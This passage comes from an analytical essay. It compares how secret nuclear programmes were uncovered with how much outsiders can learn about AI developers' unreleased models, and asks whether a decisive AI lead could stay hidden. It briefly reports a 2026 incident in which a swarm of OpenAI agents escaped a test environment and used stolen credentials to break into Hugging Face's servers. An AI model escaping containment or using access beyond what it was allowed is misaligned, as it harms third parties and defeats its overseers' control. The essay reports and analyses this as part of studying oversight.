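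South Africa hid its programme even better. In March 1993 its government announced that it had built a handful of nuclear bombs and already dismantled them. The Soviet Union and the United States had found an apparent test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, so they suspected that South Africa wanted nuclear weapons. But RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a dissertation by the intelligence analyst Brian Gordon, notes that the outside world did not know the bombs existed.

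Gordon finds the same gap in what American officials knew about Iraq and India. They knew that each government wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far it had got. They learned of India's May 1998 test from CNN.

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had bought from France as part of its open nuclear programme. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear work and moving it out of sight. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept visiting the country's main nuclear centre without noticing the secret work there. On the second day of the Gulf War in 1991, American officials said that air strikes had crippled a small programme, but it was much larger and much less damaged than they thought. UN inspectors uncovered it after the war, using powers that Iraq had to accept because it had lost. Laboratory analysis of their samples helped disprove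 Iraq's cover stories.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes two loopholes that this episode exposed: undeclared sites and purchases from abroad. The IAEA had designed its system to check nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these checks. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead, and the ordinary inspections missed them.

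### Syria and Iran

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with help from North Korea. American analysts noticed the building before they understood what it was. In spring 2007 Israel showed Washington photographs from inside it. President Bush decided not to attack, and Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

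The IAEA eventually concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. One clue was a large order of the mineral barite. Syria said it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Baker uses this example to argue that requiring governments to report on themselves is useful even when they lie, since detailed lies are easier to check.

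An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, though Baker thinks American intelligence had probably told the IAEA about it earlier. Iran hid its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. It disclosed the plant to the IAEA in September 2009, reportedly soon after learning that Western intelligence knew about it. Days later, the American, British and French leaders made it public.

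Other governments responded with sanctions, sabotage and, in 2015, an agreement limiting enrichment, which the United States left in 2018. American bombers struck both plants in June 2025, almost 23 years after Natanz became public. Both plants were publicly known by then, and for most of that time the debate was about how close Iran was to a bomb and what the consequences of stopping it would be.

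### How rivals found out

Routine inspections uncovered very little. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth case was Iraq after its defeat.

Foreign suppliers have often made secret programmes harder to hide. France and Norway, which sold Israel heavy water for Dimona, knew about the reactor before the United States identified it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya through a network that Western intelligence penetrated. In October 2003 the United States and its allies seized a shipment of his equipment on its way to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. But buying abroad does not always lead to discovery. Iraq bought heavily from Western companies in the 1980s, when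 Western governments preferred Iraq to Iran and had little wish to look closely.

Similarly, a large workforce gives a secret away only if rivals can reach some of its members. The Manhattan Project, with 129,000 employees, proved impossible to hide from the Soviets. It stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, which had few agents in the United States and almost nobody there who wanted to help them.

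Large sites are hard to hide from aircraft and satellites, but analysts may not recognise what they see. This happened with Dimona and the Syrian reactor, but not with China's missile silos.

Judging how far a secret programme has progressed is harder than finding out that it exists, and governments have both underestimated and overestimated progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In 2003 the United States overestimated Iraq's progress.

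### Gordon's framework

Gordon wanted to help analysts spot such deceptions earlier. In *Long-Term Deception* (2018), an article adapted from his dissertation, he starts with a grid devised by Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz. It sorts a deceiver's actions by whether they reveal or conceal something, and by whether that thing is fact or fiction:

| | Fact | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal** | Release true information that helps the deceiver, such as Germany's open creation of Lufthansa | Spread a falsehood, such as the invented flight of foreign bombers over Berlin in 1933 |
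| **Conceal** | Keep something real out of sight, such as the German flying school in Russia | Protect the deception itself, for example through a body that coordinates it |

Gordon's own contribution is mostly in the last box. A deception that lasts for years needs money, people and an office with enough authority to keep the story consistent, and any of these may leave traces. Germany's rearmament bureau of 1934 was one such office. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created an Oversight Committee that officially worked with UN inspectors but in practice obstructed them. Gordon therefore advises analysts to look for such bodies, and to give teams time away from daily reporting to review years of evidence together.

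The advice is sensible, but he developed it from real programmes. He says that finding no coordinating body may mean there is no deception, or that analysts need to look harder. An innocent government would struggle to clear itself under that rule. In 2002, Iraq still had security agencies experienced in deceiving inspectors, but it had no active weapons programme for them to hide.

### What secrecy does to the people inside

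Governments that keep secrets from foreigners usually also restrict what their own officials tell each other. Joseph and Poznansky use their model of government research to show how this affects a researcher and her manager, even if both want the same thing.

The researcher has an idea that needs a pilot study before anyone would consider using it. Whoever authorises the study suffers political damage k, such as blame for wasting money or harming people. Whoever approves the finished product suffers separate political damage c. In each case, the other person suffers only a fraction x of the damage. Let λ be the chance that the study turns out well enough for the manager to approve the product, and let B be the average benefit if it does.

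In an open agency, the manager has to authorise both steps. He allows the study only if

**λ(B − c) > k**

In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the study without telling him. She pays k herself, but he will pay most of c if the idea works. She therefore goes ahead if

**λ(B − xc) > k**

This condition is easier to satisfy because she bears only a fraction of c. Suppose that B = 10, c = 6, k = 2, x = 0.25 and λ = 0.3. Before subtracting its cost of 2, the study is worth 1.2 to the manager and 2.55 to the researcher, so he refuses it and she does it in secret.

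The manager also expects to gain 0.7, because he expects 1.2 from the study and pays only a quarter of its cost, or 0.5. If he asked what she was doing, he would become responsible for it and have to shut it down, leaving him with nothing. He therefore does not ask, even when finding out would be free. Joseph and Poznansky call this a "don't-ask-don't-tell" equilibrium.

The researcher is free to try ideas that look strange or likely to fail, but she bears most of the blame if someone exposes the study. The model predicts that agencies will reject more ideas after secret studies than after open ones, and that the few survivors will include some of the most important. A manager who has not watched the study has to trust the researcher's report, so the most reliable person for the work is what the article calls an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who doesn't mind what the research involves but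 would hate to see a bad product put into use.

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two American programmes of the 1950s. CORONA produced the first reconnaissance satellite. Air Force officers had pursued the idea when many people thought it unworkable, and the CIA provided a secret way to fund it. Under MKULTRA, the CIA chemist Sidney Gottlieb looked for a method of mind control and gave LSD to people without their knowledge. CIA director Allen Dulles authorised the programme in 1953 but was not told the controversial details. Joseph and Poznansky chose these cases to show how the mechanism works, and two cases can't establish how often secret programmes lead to useful inventions rather than scandals.

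The model implies that the leaders of a state hiding its strength may know less than they think about what it is hiding. The German navy discovered this in 1927, when it learned what Captain Lohmann had done with its secret funds. Secrecy also cuts researchers off from colleagues who might notice their mistakes. The article accepts the general finding that open organisations are usually more innovative, and claims only that some ideas would never survive an open review.

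### What rivals did once they knew

Syria's reactor is the only one of the eleven projects in the table that a rival destroyed soon after discovering it. Iraq had to dismantle its programme because it had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In the other cases rivals competed, negotiated, imposed sanctions or gave up.

Political scientist Vipin Narang calls states that build a bomb in secret "hiders". In *Seeking the Bomb*, he argues that they are especially disruptive because they either succeed or set off a crisis when someone finds them. "It either ends poorly for them, or it ends poorly for us," he says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, which describes South Africa's success as an anomaly. Syria fits his argument well, but Dimona fits it less well because its discovery led to years of diplomacy and then acceptance, though the country that discovered it was a friend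 of Israel.

A state that hides a programme may also lose the benefits of being open. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a statistical study of American diplomacy, finds that the United States made more friendly overtures to countries that openly had small enrichment or reprocessing laboratories, and fewer to countries that tried to keep such facilities secret. This is a correlation, and the countries that hid laboratories may already have been on worse terms with Washington. Still, it suggests that Washington often knew or suspected more than those countries hoped.

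Early detection can limit the damage without stopping a project. By Baker's account, Russia had been developing a banned missile for about five years when the United States accused it of testing the weapon, and the tests continued for roughly two more years. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, compared with more than 1,500 of the same general class before the 1987 treaty banned them. The United States then left the treaty, and Russia kept the missile.

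### Why an average would mislead

Counting from the start of construction or enrichment work, rivals took about two years to understand the secret project at Natanz, up to three for those at Dimona and Fordow, five or six for Syria's and nine for Iraq's. The average for these five projects is roughly four and a half years.

That average includes only secrets that came out. Suppose governments start ten projects. Rivals discover five after four years each, and the other five are still secret after twenty years. A historian who knows only about the discovered ones would calculate an average of four years, but the true average is at least twelve.

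A different problem makes secrets seem to have lasted longer than they did. The recorded date is often when a government announced a discovery, possibly years after its spies made it. The public record doesn't rule out that Fordow stayed secret from Western intelligence for only a few months.

Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants from 1939 to 2012. It records when each was built and operated, and whether the country may have built it in secret. It does not record when rivals found each plant, so researchers can use it to count suspected secret plants but not to measure how long they stayed hidden. It also omits any plants that nobody has discovered.

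Finished nuclear arsenals are less likely to have stayed hidden, because states usually want others to know about them. Baker notes that only two of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce them, and that new leaders sometimes expose their predecessors' secrets. Unfinished programmes are harder to rule out, even in countries that have accepted stronger inspections. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of these 132 countries.

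Detection methods have also changed. The IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s, and NTI's *Signals in the Noise* suggests that machine learning analysis of public information may eventually make it impossible to hide a nuclear weapons programme. A project like Iraq's might not stay hidden for nine years today, but governments planning a new one can study how earlier ones failed.

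## What outsiders can see of AI developers' real capabilities

Governments usually learned of secret nuclear plants from spies, suppliers or aerial photographs. AI companies reveal much more, because most of them sell what they build. But they use their best systems internally before selling them, so a rival that looks only at their products is judging the companies by older work.

An internal model is an AI system that its developer uses but has not released to the public. Every well-known commercial model starts as one. Developers spent months testing and refining each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing it, as Delaney and Acharya explain in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Companies also build some tools only for themselves, such as a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and gave to its engineers.

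A developer can keep quiet about an internal model's existence, its capabilities, or only the details of how it works. Rivals deciding whether to react mainly need to know how capable it is.

### Four recent delays

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release a model this strong at mathematics for several months. Within days of the contest, rivals therefore knew that the model existed and roughly how good it was, and OpenAI withheld only access and most of the method. If anything, OpenAI hurried to announce the result. Google DeepMind, whose model had done equally well, announced its result two days later, and its head, Demis Hassabis, said it had respected the organisers' request to wait.

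Anthropic was slower to reveal Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model was safe enough for internal use. On 26 March Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Mythos publicly accessible online. The company then confirmed that a few customers were testing the model and called it "a step change" in performance. On 7 April it published its *System Card* (2026), a long technical report on the model's abilities and risks, and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. The public got a comparable model in June, when Anthropic (2026) released it in a general version, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.

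The leak came 30 days after internal use began, and the official announcement came 42 days after. Anthropic must have known something about the model's strength even earlier, from its training. But it was probably not trying to keep Mythos secret for long. A second Fortune article (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the exposed files as early drafts of material the company was considering publishing.

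Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws, although the company's own safety policy did not require the restriction. In a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from earlier AI models. It calls this its most direct evidence on where the gains came from, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because it withheld details that were "research-sensitive". Outsiders could therefore see how good Mythos was but had to take Anthropic's word for why. The reason matters to rivals because a company whose models were already speeding up its research could expect its lead to grow.

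Even employees found Mythos's abilities hard to judge. In the first weeks of internal use, some said that it had made major research contributions on its own, but closer inspection did not support their claims. A spy who reported this talk in March would have overstated the model's abilities.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed several delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Johnson applies the six-week figure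 to the release of the latest model, but in the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei applies it to pretraining.

Delaying training is restraint, since the model does not exist yet. Holding back finished models is closer to concealment, although Anthropic did acknowledge having them. In the passages on these delays, Amodei does not name the models or say how capable they are. He says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic held a model back for even a month or two, a rival that compared only released products could therefore miss a large part of Anthropic's lead.

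Outsiders also can't easily check whether a delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would expose the pause if it were a cover, but neither offered evidence.

Developers have disclosed the least about the most recent case. On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the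 exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders know only that the companies made the discoveries "in recent months", so they can't calculate how long the companies kept them secret.

The companies gave no explicit reason for withholding the methods and dates. They said they test their models for such abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Keeping the methods private would also help give defenders time, and it would protect any lead the companies have. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign competitor could learn a lot from knowing when a model first made such a discovery.

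Partial disclosure also caused problems. The National Security Agency, speaking alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but it said jointly with two other bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Bitcoin was trading on 5 December more than 25 percent below its price four days earlier, although it was unclear whether its transaction signatures were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies were by then coordinating to calm people down.

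| Case | Existence | How capable | Details | Stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model, 2025 | Announced within days of the contest | Contest result published | Most of the method withheld | Experimental model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Secret for 30 days of internal use, then leaked | Published after 42 days | Some research withheld | Hacking ability; "research-sensitive" details |
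| Anthropic's paused releases, 2026 | Disclosed in general terms | Not given | Withheld | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Disclosed after an unknown delay | Described in general terms | Algorithms, methods and dates withheld | None given explicitly |

None of the companies in these cases said it was worried about how rivals or regulators would react. That proves little, because a company with such worries could give safety as its reason. The stronger evidence is that each company told the public something it might have kept to itself, and that only Mythos's existence came out through a leak.

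### Reasons to look weaker or stronger

A developer can benefit from keeping its best models to itself. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors a tool that could speed up their research, and they predict this motive will strengthen as AI systems get better at technical work. A known breakthrough also attracts thieves. A foreign government that steals released models will always be some months behind, so it has to steal internal ones to catch up. Companies have not always guarded their internal models well. In July 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of those belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

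Rivals may race harder if they learn how far ahead a company is, and governments may step in. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let it restore them on 1 July. With this in mind, a company might describe its next model more modestly. Johnson adds that a broad voter backlash against AI defined the midterm elections that November, so impressive announcements could also hurt a company politically.

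In September, Amodei nevertheless warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for laws to control this. A company that wanted to avoid regulation by looking weak would hardly have published either essay. But he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour, either of which, if true, would give it a reason to exaggerate.

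Commercial pressure mostly pushes companies to look strong. Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, describes this pressure on young weapons companies, in which he invests. These companies must first attract investors, then find partners whose products fit with theirs and government buyers who may not know that their technology exists. Once they have raised money, they must also keep their valuations rising. So they publish technical data, prototypes and plans for products they may never finish. Chapman worries that the Chinese military can now predict American capabilities better than it could a decade ago. His evidence is mostly his own experience, but he cites one Cold War precedent, in which the Soviet Union estimated the abilities of American spy satellites from contractors' promotional material.

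AI developers have reason to show their capabilities because they need to attract customers, investors and staff. Amodei adds a motive for companies that want to be known for safety. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors then took more interest in those practices. He writes that a company has more of this influence if it is also the leader. Even a cautious developer therefore has a reason to show that it is ahead.

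As a remedy, Chapman wants the government to classify more technology and give security clearances to many more founders, investors and bankers so that they can still learn about it. This could weaken the pressure to publicise, because a company whose backers and buyers could all see its work in private would have little need to impress anyone else. AI companies already do something similar when they let a few customers test an unreleased model. A developer that depends on public sales loses a lot of revenue if it keeps quiet for long, but it would lose much less if its main customer were a government.

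### What the law makes companies disclose

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. According to Infobae, the filing stated that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. No customer could have measured this. Rivals should treat the figures with some caution, because a company selling shares wants to impress investors and code volume is a poor measure of how quickly research is progressing.

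Under American securities law, a company that makes false statements to investors about its business, whether they overstate or understate it, risks lawsuits and penalties. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can't sue a company for staying silent unless its silence makes something it did say misleading. In the terms used for Germany and China, the law punishes understatement more readily than concealment. Companies must answer specific questions in their filings, but none requires them to announce a new internal model as such.

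System cards are more informative about what a model can do, but the developer writes them. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic's safety policy also requires its risk reports to cover an internal model only when the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

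California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover AI developers' internal use of their models. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public does not see these summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish. A few state officials could therefore learn that a company has a dangerous internal model while its competitors remain unaware of it.

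The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, which can be well before the model is finished. The Commission therefore learns that a large model is coming but not how capable it will be. The rules cover models that a company puts on the European market but largely exempt those it uses only for internal work that its products do not depend on.

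An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in October that the system amounts to licensing in practice, given that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Other countries and the public do not automatically learn what the government learns, and a model that a company never intends to release need not go through the process.

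Amodei wants the law to apply earlier. In passages that Lifland (2026) discusses in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block internal use as well as releases. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports these proposals but expects unavoidable disputes about when to block a model, because the science of assessing risk is still weak. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

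### Outside evaluators

A developer can also choose to give outsiders access. Anthropic has given what it calls "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wants them to check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. If they have such access, they would be hard to deceive about whether a strong internal model exists. But because their job is to judge safety, they may tell the public that a company is behaving responsibly without revealing to rivals how far ahead it is.

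Outside scrutiny has produced detailed information once. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. Amodei drew on the report when he argued that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI might have found it difficult to keep the break-in quiet because the victim was another company. An internal model that never touches anyone else's computers would leave no evidence of this kind for outsiders to find.

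### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees know more than any evaluator, and in October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI drew attention to what they are allowed to share. The company had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

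OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It told Forlini (2026: *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

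Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for the access to be removed, the IT department failed to do it, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

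They also denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a secret technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model. They said the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to AI systems that are hard to monitor. Details of OpenAI's unpublished research reached the press, whoever the source was.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave their handling of information as the reason. They disagree about the motive, and neither has published documents that would settle it. The letter concedes that Balesni shared edited material outside the company, but says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the rules allowed rather than what the three did.

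OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its research, and an employee who shares too much with an evaluator could help a competitor. But the dismissals may make other staff more reluctant to talk to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues fear this, and that OpenAI will also use the case to limit METR's access. SB 53 would not fully protect employees in this position. It covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, and it does not mention private evaluators.

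Staff still speak out on the larger questions. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for slower AI development. Employees can more easily say in public that progress is too fast than reveal how capable an unreleased model is.

### Chinese chips and models

Chinese developers may lose a supplier if they reveal where their chips come from, because the United States restricts the chips and machinery they can buy. American companies face a different risk, which is that revealing their strength may invite regulation at home.

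In August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without a launch event and without saying who had made its processor. The Canadian firm TechInsights took a phone apart and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the processor with 7-nanometre technology. American controls were meant to keep China from reaching technology that advanced.

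The surprise was smaller than it seemed, because TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. Anyone following the industry could have known that the technology existed, but it was still unclear how many good chips SMIC could make. Raimondo told Congress that she was upset by the timing but had no evidence that China could produce such chips "at scale". Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, but officials had been preparing those changes before the phone appeared. In 2024 it also revoked some licences that let American companies sell chips to Huawei.

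Huawei could not have kept the processor secret while selling it to millions of people. For a while, it more easily hid where it got some of its AI chips. In 2024 TechInsights found a component made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries to a Chinese customer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The component's origin is well established, but the quantity is less certain; government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million.

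In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of developing the model. When DeepSeek's next model, R1, became famous in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a day.

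Others doubted that DeepSeek had so little computing power. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, said without giving evidence that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips and could not admit this because of the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that it had about 50,000 chips, but that only some 10,000 were H100s and the rest were weaker types. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

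These claims do not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's paper, since a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run. Nobody has publicly proved how many chips DeepSeek had or how it got them. Its models' abilities were never secret, because anyone could download the models and test them. If DeepSeek did understate its resources, that made it look more threatening, because getting the same results with fewer chips takes more skill.

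The closest case to hidden rearmament is a reported Chinese project to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most complex tool used in making advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it may not export them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. Some recruits worked under false names, and Huawei helped coordinate the effort. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

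Reuters relied on anonymous sources, so the prototype's existence is a credible allegation rather than an established fact, and its quality is even harder to judge. The project would have reason to stay secret, because the team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines and from Japanese suppliers, and other governments could try to cut off that supply. If the reported dates are right, the project became public within a year of the prototype's completion and several years before anyone expected it to produce useful chips. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

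## Could a decisive AI lead be kept hidden?

A decisive AI lead would let a company or country impose its will on rivals before they could catch up or stop it. Developers already keep models to themselves for weeks or months, but a lead of a few months is not decisive. No developer is known to have had a decisive lead, so the evidence on whether one could stay hidden consists of arguments, estimates and imagined scenarios.

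Two short pieces from 2025 argue that a decisive AI lead could be kept hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* for the AI Futures Project, which he leads. The other piece, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, is an Effective Altruism Forum post that carries a warning that it may not meet readers' standards of rigour. Both are about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast.

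Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that, by default, the first AGI will be a closely guarded secret for some months. The forum post makes a weaker claim, calling a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

### Three secrets and three audiences

A developer could try to hide that a project exists, how capable its systems are, or how far ahead of everyone else they are. How hard this is depends on whom it wants to deceive. The judgements in this table are rough and apply to a project with computing power on the scale of today's leading companies.

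| Secret | From the public | From the home government | From rival intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Hard for more than a year or two | Very hard | Hard |
| How capable its systems are | Feasible for months | Feasible if officials don't ask | Uncertain, and depends mostly on spies |
| How far ahead it is | Feasible for months | Feasible, since officials may not know what foreign rivals have | Uncertain, but rivals at least know their own models |

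OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known, so only a new project, probably a government one, could hope to keep its existence secret. Existing companies can still hide how capable their AI is. Because competitors can do the same, the leading company may not know how far ahead it is.

Public scores probably hid a developer's strength on a small scale in November 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous best was 169. On the 17th, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Developers usually test models for months before releasing them, so OpenAI probably had most of that strength when Anthropic took the record, and the two companies were probably much closer than the public scores showed.

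Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to stay secret from the public and most of the US government, but not from the Chinese leadership, the rival with the most reason to interfere. He compares it to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks the AGI project's leaders would tell the White House even if they had bad intentions, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one whom the company had already brought in would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

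China could also be the one hiding a lead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways China might handle a model as powerful as Claude Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

Large secret projects have usually needed many people, any of whom might talk. Kokotajlo and the forum post both argue that AI research will need fewer people as AI systems take over the work. Kokotajlo expects that only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were trustworthy.

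The forum post describes a scenario in which a very small group of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. It compares the AI workers to the staff of a secret North Korean military project who can't leave the site for years, face regular interrogation and know that someone is reading everything they write. Human researchers would find such conditions miserable and might do worse work. A company can already impose most of these conditions on AI systems easily, since it can store everything the systems read and write.

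But an AI workforce may not be discreet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers led to an outside investigation of the company. A company that gave thousands of agents large budgets and little supervision would be trusting them not to do something similar.

The company would also still have employees outside the secret project, and some would notice where colleagues and computing power had gone. A reviewer of the forum post doubted that companies could reorganise around AI workers so quickly, or that they would ignore their employees' wishes. According to the post, these points are reasonable but make only a small difference.

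Even if an employee spoke out, people might not believe them. The forum post suggests that a researcher who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun would sound like everyone else who exaggerates what AI can do. A reader replied that the researcher would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large amount of internal correspondence. The post's author then became somewhat more optimistic that a whistleblower could be believed.

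This part of the argument has become dated since 2025. Anthropic now says openly that AI is speeding up its research, so an employee who leaked only that would reveal nothing new. The size of the speedup is still secret, and it is harder to convey in a single document.

An intelligence service doesn't need to convince the public and can compare a leak with what it learns elsewhere. It may also be able to steal information directly. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former cyberoperatives and executives at leading AI companies, about how the United States could secure a national AI project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, interviewees told Gladstone that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American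 technology company's AI data centre. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the story. One theft also doesn't show whether spies would learn about a new model within weeks or only after a year.

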